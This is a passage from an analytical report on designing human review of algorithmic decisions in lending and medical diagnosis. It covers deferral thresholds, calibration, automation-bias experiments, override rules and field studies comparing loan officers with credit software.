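If a lender receives 10,000 applications a month and 20% fall in the band, analysts have 2,000 files to read. At 15 minutes each, that takes 500 hours. If the team has only 400 hours, it can read 1,600 files. Rushing to read all 2,000 would lower s below the value the lender assumed when it set the band.

Dropping the files near the edges of the band makes more sense, because review is worth least there. The lender can do this by raising c in the formulas until only 1,600 files remain inside the band. The increase accounts for the more valuable file that the analyst could have read in the same 15 minutes.

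*FiFAR* (2023), a dataset for testing how to share fraud cases between software and analysts, includes a cruder method as a baseline. It declines the riskiest 5% of cases, sends analysts as many of the next riskiest as they have time to review, and accepts the rest. This uses all of the analysts' time without overloading them. But the risk level needed for review rises with the number of cases, so a suspicious application that an analyst would review in a quiet week can be accepted without review in a busy one.

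Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, show that when the number of experts is limited, the best cut-off for passing on a case depends on the queue. In their model, a language model answers questions and can pass any of them to an expert. Passing one on uses the expert's time and delays later cases, so the system should do it only if the expected harm of a wrong answer outweighs the combined burden. They assume that experts always answer correctly, which is not true of loan officers, and they tested the method on mathematics and medical questions. A bank that used it would also have to explain why it treated applicants with identical files differently depending on the length of the queue.

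Reviewers also differ from one another. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) considers a fraud analyst who is better than her colleagues at everything. Ideally she would get the cases they are most likely to get wrong, but a method that picks the most accurate person would send her every case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and Jesus, 2024) tests a method that assigns cases within each analyst's limit. It cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with simpler methods. The analysts were simulated, and the researchers work for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, so a bank should run its own trial before relying on the figure.

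### Whether the score means what it says

A cut-off of 3.6% is useful only if about 3.6% of the applicants with that score default. A score with this property is called calibrated. A bank can check calibration by counting the defaults among past loans that the model gave roughly the same risk. If 120 of 2,000 loans rated at 3% defaulted, their true risk was 6%, and the bank automatically approved 2,000 applications that belonged in the review band.

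A model can rank applicants perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If it estimates everyone's risk at half the true level, the order doesn't change, so the model still does very well on any test of ranking, but both cut-offs are in the wrong place. A recession can cause a model that worked well a year earlier to underestimate risk in this way.

A common way to measure a language model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times and count how often the answers match. Nine matching answers out of ten do not mean a 90% chance of being right, so Saketos and colleagues use experts' corrections to estimate the real accuracy at each level of agreement. Their system starts with a pessimistic estimate and sends more cases to people until it has evidence. If the estimate started too high, the system would accept answers that nobody checked and never collect the corrections needed to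 lower it.

A bank sees outcomes only for the loans it approves, so it can test its lower cut-off fairly well but has much less evidence about its upper one.

### Why groups get different amounts of review

The same pair of cut-offs can send groups to review at very different rates, even when the groups are equally creditworthy and the score is calibrated for both. Suppose 8% of borrowers default in each of two groups of 1,000. The first group has long credit records. The model estimates a 2% risk of default for 700 of them, 10% for 200 and 46% for 100, and all three figures are correct. The second group has too few records to distinguish one borrower from another, so the model gives everyone 8%, which is also correct on average. If analysts review everyone with a score between 3.6% and 17.8%, they review 200 people from the first group and all 1,000 from the second.

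People may disagree about whether this is unfair. The second group gets human attention, and an analyst might find good applicants whom the model could not identify. But nobody in that group gets an instant approval, while 700 people in the first group do. People in the second group also wait longer, have to supply more documents, and are more exposed to an individual employee's prejudices about particular life circumstances, which HIIG lists among the influences on credit decisions.

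A score can also be calibrated overall but wrong for a small group. For example, a bank might rate 10,000 borrowers at a 3% risk of default. If 9,500 of them default at a rate of 2.8% and the other 500 at 7%, the overall rate is almost exactly 3%. The check described above would miss the error, even though the 500 belong in the review band. The bank can detect it only by counting defaults separately for each group, which requires enough cases in each.

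Designers can write some of these concerns into the rule that routes cases. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) describes one such rule, which caps the share of cases that go to people and requires error rates to be equal across groups. Review rates can still differ, because a group for which the software makes more mistakes may need more review to reach the same error rate.

### Patients in place of profits

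Medicine had the review band before the software that now uses it existed. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. A doctor should not treat below the lower threshold, should treat without further tests above the upper one, and should test and act on the result between them. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give formulas for these thresholds that match the two for lending, with the test in place of the reviewer, the harm of treating a healthy person in place of g, and the benefit of treating an ill person in place of l. The test's cost includes any harm it does to the patient.

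For mammograms, the "test" is a radiologist's reading and the "treatment" is a recall. Suppose the radiologist has 80% sensitivity and 96% specificity, as in the first section, and one unnecessary recall is as bad as the cost of 50 readings. If missing a cancer is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary recall, a radiologist should read every image with a cancer risk above about 1 in 1,300. If it is only 20 times as bad, the cut-off rises to about 1 in 270. The average risk in that example was 1 in 200, so the weight given to a missed cancer could determine whether a large share of women have their images read by a radiologist at all.

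Bernstein and colleagues calculated how different cut-offs on the software's scale would have affected the reading of 114,229 past mammograms from one American centre. With a cut-off of 0.20, radiologists would have had 75% fewer mammograms to read. Skipping the rest would have missed 141 cancers that radiologists had caught, but avoided 5,803 recalls of healthy women, or about 41 false alarms for each missed cancer. A cut-off of 0.05 would have reduced the reading by 36%, missed 30 such cancers and avoided 2,444 false alarms, or about 81 for each missed cancer.

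Bernstein and colleagues estimate a net 121 extra missed cancers at the higher cut-off and zero at the lower. Both figures assume that radiologists would catch 30% of the cancers they had previously missed among the remaining images. That 30% is hypothetical, so a hospital should not treat the lower cut-off as proven safe.

No formula can determine how much weight to give false alarms and missed cases. The Swedish women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* (2024) clearly preferred more false alarms to missed cancers. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025) describes the consequences of false alarms, including needless imaging, repeated check-ups and biopsies that rarely find anything. The interviews covered only a small number of women, and people who have had a needless biopsy may weigh it differently from people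 imagining one.

The weight doctors give to each kind of error can differ greatly from the calculated weight. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, reviewed studies of how likely tuberculosis must be before treatment is worthwhile. Calculations based on the harms of the disease and the drugs gave thresholds of 2% to 3%, but most physicians said they would not treat below 20% to 50%. A 50% threshold implies that leaving a case untreated is as bad as treating someone unnecessarily, while a 2% threshold implies that it is 49 times as bad. One explanation is that doctors feel worse about harm they cause than about harm they allow.

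The right threshold also depends on the patient. In a South African study that de Rooij and colleagues describe, doctors judged invented cases of people with HIV. Their answers implied a treatment threshold of about 80% for a stable hospital patient and 3.4% for an unstable one. A single cut-off for both would be badly wrong for at least one of them.

The weights matter again when software and a doctor disagree about an image. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) combined software with one emergency physician's readings of chest X-rays. Acting when either raised an alarm would have given a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. Acting only when both raised one would have increased specificity to 99.5% but cut sensitivity to 45%.

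### Learning when to defer

A review band based on risk is based on the assumption that a reviewer helps most with middling scores. Learning to defer tests this by training a model on data to predict when the person will do better than the machine. An older approach, which *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) traces to a 1970 paper by Chow, lets the machine decline cases for a fixed penalty, regardless of whether the person who receives them will do any better. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) explains that learning to defer, which researchers developed from 2018 onwards, includes the human's accuracy in the model.

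The best-known medical example is CoDoC, from Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. The preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), describes a system designed as an add-on to existing diagnostic software that a hospital cannot alter. For each past case, CoDoC requires the software's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy. It then estimates how often the clinician and the software were right at each score. Because cancers are rare, it smooths these estimates using cases with similar scores. It defers to the clinician wherever the clinician's estimated accuracy is higher, given how the hospital weighs missed cancers against false alarms.

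The main test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had cancer. The original double reading caught 67.6% of the cancers and correctly cleared 96.1% of the healthy women. When CoDoC passed selected cases to the same double reading and left the rest to the software, 68.3% of the cancers were caught and 96.9% of the healthy women were cleared. Recalls would have fallen from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women, and readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. The abstract reports 25% fewer false positives, but the rise from 96.1% to 96.9% implies about 20% fewer.

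CoDoC also deferred more often for women over 70, although it had no information about age. The extra human reading was justified in this case because the diagnostic software was significantly worse than the radiologists at clearing healthy women in that group.

Deferral did not always help. In tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC improved the results of three of five commercial systems. The other two, which were the strongest, already did much better than the radiologists. Even when Dvijotham and colleagues fitted the deferral rule for these two to the test cases, which gives it an unfair advantage, they found almost nothing to gain. A hospital can run the same check on its own past cases before paying for a review step.

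All of this research used radiologists' past readings. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, call it "purely theoretical" and note that it was not done in real clinical settings. The radiologists had read a normal mix of images without knowing that software would pick cases for them, so their accuracy on a stream of difficult cases is unknown.

*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) extended the idea to scarring of the liver. Software was better at recognising early disease, and radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis. Routing cases between them cut the number that needed a radiologist by 74% to 92%.

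The newest clinical test, in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026), is less favourable to the original deferral method. On 324 chest X-rays, the software alone was right 92.0% of the time and the radiologists 91.9%, and the original deferral method did no better than the software. Adding a third option, sending the case to a radiologist together with the software's opinion, raised accuracy to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to radiologists.

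That is a large gain, but it comes from a small set of images, and Sun and colleagues had to pool the radiologists into one average reader because different people had read different images. A version given only the condition to check for, such as an enlarged heart, did as well as versions given more information. The gain may come mostly from learning which conditions suit which reader, which a hospital could write down as a simple list. Sun and colleagues describe their study as the first to test learning to defer on medical images with real human readings, but the CoDoC study had also used real readings.

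Lenders will find learning to defer harder to adopt, because they only learn whether an applicant would repay if they approve the loan. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* points out that the method needs the true outcome to judge the human's decisions, so it cannot handle such selective labels.

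## How to design the review so that it can change the outcome

We treated the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity as given in the previous section's formulas. Both depend partly on how the organisation sets up the review, including what the reviewer sees, how long she has and what consequences she faces if she disagrees with the machine.

### Whether the machine answers first

The simplest arrangement shows the machine's answer as soon as the reviewer opens the case. This is quick and helps whenever the answer is right, but it risks anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

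In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured how much wrong advice affects radiologists' accuracy. They asked 27 radiologists to place 50 mammograms in BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggested category was right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category for 82.3% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

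The researchers made up the suggestions, and *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to a real product. Few hospitals would keep software that was wrong 30% of the time. Rarer errors might do less damage in total, but they might also be harder to catch because readers stop expecting them.

Experience gave more protection in a later test, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025). Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without software that marked suspected aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel). On scans that the software marked falsely, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. Nine readers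 are too few to be conclusive. A marked vessel may also be easier to check than a suggested category, because the reader can look at the exact spot.

Alternatively, the reviewer can record her own answer before seeing the machine's, then decide whether to change it. This gives the organisation an independent judgement and a record of how often the machine's answer changed it. But the reviewer has to work through every case from the start, so the software saves less time than intended.

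Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared showing physicians a model's answer before or after they gave their own. Seventy US physicians diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its reasoning with theirs. Those who saw the model's answer first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the model's view and 82% after. The 3-point gap between 85% and 82% could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 points higher, a difference less likely to be due to chance.

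This trial doesn't show that the machine should go first when the reviewer's job is to catch its errors. The researchers planted no errors, and the model alone averaged 87%, so moving closer to its answers usually raised a physician's score. The trial didn't test the harm from anchoring, which occurs when the machine's advice is wrong. When a missed error would be serious, asking for the reviewer's own answer before showing the machine's is still the safer choice, though the evidence for it is indirect.

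Everett and colleagues also found that the model anchored on the physicians' diagnoses, despite instructions to disregard the physician's view. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's output 48% of the time when the model had been given them, and 3% of the time when it had not. A hospital that wants a second opinion from a language model should therefore have the model analyse the case before anyone enters the physician's opinion.

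### Whether to show reasons

A reviewer who knows why the machine gave an answer may notice that the reason is absurd, but a reason can also make a wrong answer more convincing. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can check it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

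*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease explained each patient's breathing failure. They saw two cases without AI and then six with it. Three of the six came with advice from a reasonably accurate model and three with advice from a deliberately biased one, for example a model that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps, coloured overlays showing which parts of the X-ray influenced the model.

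| Advice shown | Change from the 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points |
| Accurate model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The heat maps should have revealed that the model was biased, because they highlighted things like bone density instead of the lungs. Yet clinicians who saw them did only 2.3 points better than those who did not. The margin of error runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the heat maps may have helped modestly, but they did not fully offset the harm from the biased model. The Hospitalist reports that most of this harm was lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients did not have. The study was an online survey, and clinicians might look more carefully with a real patient in front of them.

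Heat maps have also added little benefit when the AI's advice was accurate. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and a heat map. The difference between the last two figures is small enough to be due to chance.

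Reasons seem to help more when they point to evidence the reviewer can check. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant for court staff in Los Angeles who check debt collectors' claims against people who have not responded to a lawsuit. For each legal requirement, the assistant recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quotes the passages in the file that support its answer. Sixty-six law students reviewed 12 cases each, some with the assistant and some without. With it, students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster on each requirement. They caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations but accepted some that they would probably have rejected on their own.

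A lender could copy this by linking each reason to its source. If the reason were "three missed payments", a link to the bank statement could let the analyst see that two of them were only a day late. A bar chart of the model's most important factors would not show this. But the court experiment did not compare quotations with other kinds of explanation, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the quotations.

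### Time per case

The court's own record shows that staff miss defects when they have too little time. Worledge and colleagues estimate that its attorneys spend four minutes on each file, or roughly four seconds a page for an average file of about 55 pages. Research assistants who applied the same requirements for an audit took 14 minutes. In a sample of more than 90 requests for judgment, the court rejected none on the grounds the researchers audited, although six had defects that should have led to rejection. The attorneys had no AI, so automation bias cannot explain these misses.

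In the experiment, students without the assistant rejected 73% of the files with such defects. They had up to ten minutes per case, but they also had 80 minutes of training and a checklist, so time alone doesn't explain the difference. The percentage is imprecise because there were only 11 such defects.

Longer reviews are expensive. At 2,000 files a month, going from 4 to 14 minutes per file adds 333 hours, the work of more than two full-time reviewers. The extra time is wasted if the reviewer has nothing to check, like the employee in the earlier example who could not open the file. Making each check quicker may be a better use of money. People defer to software more when its output is harder to verify, according to the research summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education. An organisation can set the workload by timing a few careful reviewers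 on real files, instead of dividing the number of files by the number of staff.

### Authority to override

The front-desk staff in HIIG's study could see the score but normally had no authority to change a clear red or green, so even reading the file carefully could not change the result. Reviewers need the authority to override the score, and most of the legal tests described earlier require it, although any override can be a mistake.

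Suppose a bank's software decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer corrects 30 of those errors but also overturns 40 of the 950 correct decisions. The total rises from 50 errors to 60, even though she caught most of the software's mistakes. Now suppose the bank requires her to name the fact in the file that justifies each override. If this halves her wrong overrides to 20 and she still corrects 25 of the software's errors, the total falls to 45. A bank would also weigh false approvals and false refusals differently, as in the previous section.

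Rules for overriding the machine can easily go too far. If an override needs a written reason and a manager's signature while agreement needs one click, a tired reviewer will agree with the machine. A bank can reduce this imbalance by also asking for a short reason on a random sample of agreements. It can also let reviewers override without a signature and have a manager check a sample of overrides later.

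Everett and colleagues required physicians who had answered before using the model to state whether they were keeping or revising their answer. Revisions raised scores on the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12, but the model was usually right. None of the trials in this section compared different override rules, so a bank has to test its own.

### Pay and targets

A target of 60 files a day rewards reviewers for agreeing with the machine, because an override takes longer to write up. A bonus for overrides would reward them for changing even correct decisions. Paying for results comes closer to what the bank wants, but the bank can only see whether approved borrowers repay (the selective labels problem). An officer would lose money when a borrower defaulted but not when she turned away someone who would have repaid, so she would have a reason to refuse too often.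 The next section describes experiments that varied loan officers' incentives.

Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce automation bias. This is plausible, but his mammogram experiment did not test it. Accountability can also increase the bias, because an officer can blame the machine for a mistake if she followed it but not if she overrode it. To avoid this, a manager can take a random sample of her decisions, including those where she agreed with the machine, and judge their quality by what was in the file at the time.

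### Training and warnings

Training appeals to managers because it doesn't require them to change the process. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

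Physicians in the trial who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those who received the flawed set averaged 73.3%. About 70% of each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped, only that it did not fully protect them from wrong advice. No group worked without AI, so the gap measures the harm of wrong advice compared with right advice.

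A follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), added warnings at the moment of decision. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations again contained errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's usual accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on combined ratings from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9 points).

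This is the best direct evidence that changing the screen can reduce automation bias, although the trial tested both warnings together and can't separate their effects. The traffic light is itself machine advice, so if all the rating models make the same mistake, a wrong answer gets a green light and the physician has even less reason to doubt it.

The mammogram experiment began with ten correct suggestions to establish the system's credibility. A training course that shows only the software's successes may have the same effect, so new reviewers should also practise on cases the software is known to get wrong. A hospital can later check whether the training's effect has lasted by mixing test cases with known answers into normal work, as a later section explains.

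### Keeping up skill

A reviewer who relies on software for long enough may lose the ability to notice its mistakes. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for a loss of skill at four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

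A drop of 6 in every 100 patients is large, and these were experienced doctors. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed too, such as the mix of patients or the workload. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have become less attentive when the software was off, which would be easier to reverse.

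Physicians interviewed for *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* also named loss of skill as a risk, although most did not fear losing their clinical autonomy. The interviews did not measure their performance.

The obvious remedy is to have reviewers do some cases without the software. A hospital has to weigh this against the benefit those patients would miss. Practising on old cases with known results avoids the problem for image reading, but not for a hands-on procedure like colonoscopy. In a bank, analysts who see only the yellow band could also regularly judge a few clear green and red applications without seeing the score. They would then remember what an ordinary application looks like and could take over if the system failed.

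### Whether required oversight gives false assurance

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that these policies assume, without testing, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If they can't, requiring a reviewer makes things worse, because an agency can buy a flawed system, point to the reviewer as the safeguard and avoid blame for the harm. As *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) notes, Green proposed moving from human to institutional oversight. Under his proposal, an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned form of oversight works.

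Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, extend the criticism to the phrase "human in the loop". They compare its use to greenwashing, in which a company makes its product sound kinder to the environment than it is. They ask what effect the person has on decisions and whether there is evidence of it, and would call the arrangement humanwashing if no effect is evident. The paper is an argument and contains no new data.

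Its main evidence is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. According to Wilson and colleagues' summary, people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combinations did worse in decision tasks but better in tasks that involved creating something. They also did better when the person outperformed the AI, and worse when the AI outperformed the person. A reviewer can make the results worse than the AI's alone by overturning more correct decisions than wrong ones, as in the example above.

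The meta-analysis compares each combination of human and AI with the better of the two alone, so a team can improve as its software improves and still fall further behind the software alone. The comparison therefore does not show that outcomes get worse as models improve, which Wilson and colleagues infer may happen. The meta-analysis also found that people with AI generally did better than people without it. That finding is more useful to a hospital that will not let software decide alone.

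Defenders of human review can argue that the failures came from poor design. In the mammogram and chest X-ray experiments, people saw a wrong answer before forming their own and had little help checking it. A comparison of two trials supports this argument. In a 2024 trial, researchers randomly assigned 50 physicians to work on written cases with or without access to a standard language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring with a model of similar strength, but had it set out where it agreed and disagreed with the physician. The gain over unaided physicians rose to between 7 and 10 points. Some of the increase may come from experience with AI, because only 8% of their physicians had never used generative AI, compared with 32%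 in the earlier trial.

The court experiment is the strongest evidence for the reply. The assistant alone was more accurate than the unaided students on all seven legal requirements, and Vaccaro and colleagues found losses in that situation. But students with the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven. Those differences could be due to chance.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) compared notes written in ordinary clinics by doctors who had received a chatbot's report on the patient with notes by doctors who had not. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets, which suggests that doctors were not copying the report, but does not show that they would have caught an error in it.

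The findings support Green on the point that matters most for a regulator, which is that having a qualified person look at each case does not ensure that errors are caught. Physicians with 20 hours of training followed planted errors, and attorneys employed by a court to check files let through every defective request in the sample. A rule that required only a qualified reviewer would have accepted both arrangements. But the results with quotations and warnings count against the stronger claim that people cannot review decisions effectively. Most of the evidence on both sides comes from written cases with no real patient or borrower, so a bank or hospital that relies on human review should have to show that its own reviewers catch errors.

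### Signs of rubber-stamping

An organisation can look for signs that its review is failing in records it probably already has. The best-known sign is an override rate near zero, but a low rate is ambiguous without an estimate of the software's error rate. Suppose a separate check of sampled files shows that the software is wrong in 6% of the cases that go to review. A reviewer who catches half of those errors should override at least 3% of recommendations, or about 6 in every 200. The chance that she would override none in 200 files is about 1 in 440.

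Very short decision times are easier to interpret, because nobody can read a 55-page file in 40 seconds. Averages can hide them, since one 20-minute review and nine 40-second reviews average 2.6 minutes. A manager should therefore look at the share of decisions made faster than a careful colleague could read the file. Recording whether the reviewer opened the documents also helps. Some quick decisions are fine, for example when the first page shows that the applicant is under age.

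The third sign is that overrides cluster by reviewer instead of by case. Suppose five analysts each receive 400 files at random from the same review band, and together they override 4%. Each should have about 16 overrides, and chance alone would usually keep the number between 8 and 24. If four of them have 2 each and the fifth has 72, whether an applicant gets an override depends mostly on which analyst reviews the file.

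The number of overrides does not show which analysts are at fault. The analyst with 72 may be careless or prejudiced, or may be the only one reading the files. The bank can find out more by giving the same 50 files to two analysts without telling either. If they override the same files, they are responding to something in those files. If one overrides ten and the other none, a third person needs to read those ten.

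## What human review adds in lending

Human review of loans is worthwhile if reviewers improve enough decisions to cover their cost. Repayment is a simple outcome to measure, but a lender only sees it for the people it lends to. This problem, known as selective labels, limits every study of human review in lending.

### The outcomes nobody sees

Suppose a loan officer and a credit model judge the same 1,000 applications, and each would approve 700. Both would approve 600 of the same applications. The bank follows the officer's decisions, and 12 of those 600 borrowers default. It also lends to 100 people the model would have refused, and 9 of them default, bringing the officer's total to 21. The model would have lent to a different 100 people, but the officer turned them away, so nobody knows how many would have defaulted. The model's total would be 17 if 5 of them had defaulted and 27 if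 15 had, so the bank can't tell from its records, however many years they cover, whether the model would have had fewer defaults than the officer.

An officer who uses soft information well refuses applicants who are riskier than their scores suggest. Assuming that refused applicants would have repaid as often as approved ones with the same score would therefore hide the skill the researcher wants to measure.

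Lenders have better ways around the problem. A lender can approve a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse, and accept the losses. It can also randomly assign applications to human reviewers or software, and compare its earnings from the two groups of applications.

Another method needs no experiment, as long as officers receive applications at random and some are more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient officer approves 800 of 1,000 applicants and a strict one approves 600 of another 1,000. The bank knows which of the lenient officer's 800 borrowers defaulted, so a researcher can have the model reject the 200 it rates riskiest. If the remaining 600 default less often than the strict officer's 600, the model did better at the same approval rate. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) uses this method to compare an algorithm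 with judges who decide on bail.

### Underwriters against a machine

One of the ten largest car lenders in the United States introduced automated underwriting in 2013 and randomly assigned each application to either the software or a human underwriter, who decides whether to lend and sets the terms. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) compared the results. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to some 140,000 loans.

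The software's loans returned 29.1%, compared with 26.4% for the underwriters' loans. They were also 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, a relative reduction of about 7%. Part of the extra profit came from borrowers, whose interest rates were 0.44 percentage points higher on the software's loans. On a $20,000 loan, that adds a little under $90 in interest in the first year.

The underwriters' incentives explain some of the gap. Lenders bid against each other for these loans, so an underwriter who wants to win business has a reason to offer risky borrowers too good a deal. This lender had stricter rules and higher rates for high-risk borrowers borrowing more than 125% of the car's value. Underwriters could still make competitive offers just below that limit, and the loans they approved there went to riskier borrowers at lower rates. After three years, the software's loans just below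 the limit had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters'.

The software's lead was also larger on complex loans, which Jansen and colleagues define as those whose outcome is hardest to predict. On average, human discretion did not help with these loans, though the researchers had thought it might. Many of the borrowers have low credit scores or large debts relative to income.

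Because the lender assigned applications at random, the software and the underwriters started with similar applicants. Selective labels still matter, because only about 7% of applications became loans and the two sides may have ended up with different borrowers. The results are also averages per loan, so they do not show which side earned more in total from its half of the applications. This software beat these underwriters, which is a reason not to replace it with them. But nobody in the experiment reviewed the software's decisions, and a reviewer who corrected a few of its mistakes might have improved the results further.

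### Giving lenders more discretion

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) comes closer to testing human review. It studied trade credit, which a supplier gives when it delivers goods and lets the customer pay later. Suppliers often rely on outside firms to score their customers. One such firm, Credit2B, recommended a credit limit for each customer, and many of its clients needed the recommendation for their own approval paperwork.

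In November 2018 the researchers gave a random half of 428 suppliers an on-screen slider. It started at the recommended limit, and suppliers could move it up or down to reflect what they knew about the customer. The other half saw only the recommendation. Suppliers with the slider departed further from the model, mostly through a few large increases and a larger number of small cuts.

Over the next two months, late payments fell 13% more among suppliers with the slider than among the others. The improvement came almost entirely from private companies with no social media accounts. For listed companies, and for private ones with accounts, the extra discretion made no clear difference. A supplier's own knowledge adds little once a company publishes enough about itself. But a supplier that sells to a small workshop every week may know that the workshop has just won a large order, and the model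 has no data on that.

Discretion made payment worse for customers that many suppliers competed for. Suppliers with the slider also had a much larger increase in orders, so they may have deliberately accepted slower payment in exchange for sales, whereas the model accounted only for the risk of late payment.

This is good evidence that reviewers can add something to a score, because the slider was assigned at random. But people made decisions in both groups, and across the whole sample the amount lent differed from the recommendation by 62% on average, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. Two months is a short time, and a payment a few weeks late is a much milder problem than a default. The researchers did not register their plan in advance, so results about particular types of customer are more likely to be chance findings, though they ran a separate statistical check for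 this. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

### A lender that brought its officers back

A lender to small businesses in Zhejiang, China, left lending decisions to officers alone from 2016 to 2020 and to software alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Regulators then capped its interest rates at 24%, which limited how much more it could charge risky borrowers. It also wanted to reach a broader set of small businesses, for whom soft information probably mattered more. So it brought officers back to work alongside the software, recruiting experienced people from other institutions.

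The software now recommends whether to approve a loan, and the amount, interest rate and term. A randomly chosen officer talks to the applicant online for about half an hour, makes the final decision and writes down the reasons. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. It compares the profit on each loan with an estimate of what the lender would have earned on the software's terms.

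The officers' loans earned 13,153 yuan on average, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan on the software's terms. The officers' contribution, measured for each loan as a share of the money lent, averaged only 0.209%, or 209 yuan per 100,000. The officers reduced profit on about 43% of loans.

The profit figures also leave out the officers' pay. The average gain of 1,044 yuan per loan has to cover half an hour of an officer's time, plus the time officers spent on an unknown number of applicants they refused.

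In one example from the paper, whether the officer's decision helped the lender depends on how much the borrower is assumed to have taken out under the software's terms. The software recommended a credit limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest, but the officer granted 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower took out 100,000, and the lender earned 5,933 yuan. Chen and colleagues assume that with half the limit, she would have borrowed half as much. The lender would then have earned 3,491 yuan, less than under the officer's terms. But the software's limit also allowed her to borrow the full 100,000. If she had, the lender would have earned 6,982 yuan, over 1,000 more than it did.

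Chen and colleagues defend their assumption by showing that borrowers with higher limits borrow more in their data. But officers may also give higher limits to people who have asked for more money. When the researchers instead assumed that borrowers would take the same amount, up to the software's limit, most of their findings about what helps and harms officers' decisions became weaker.

### Refusals that officers overturned

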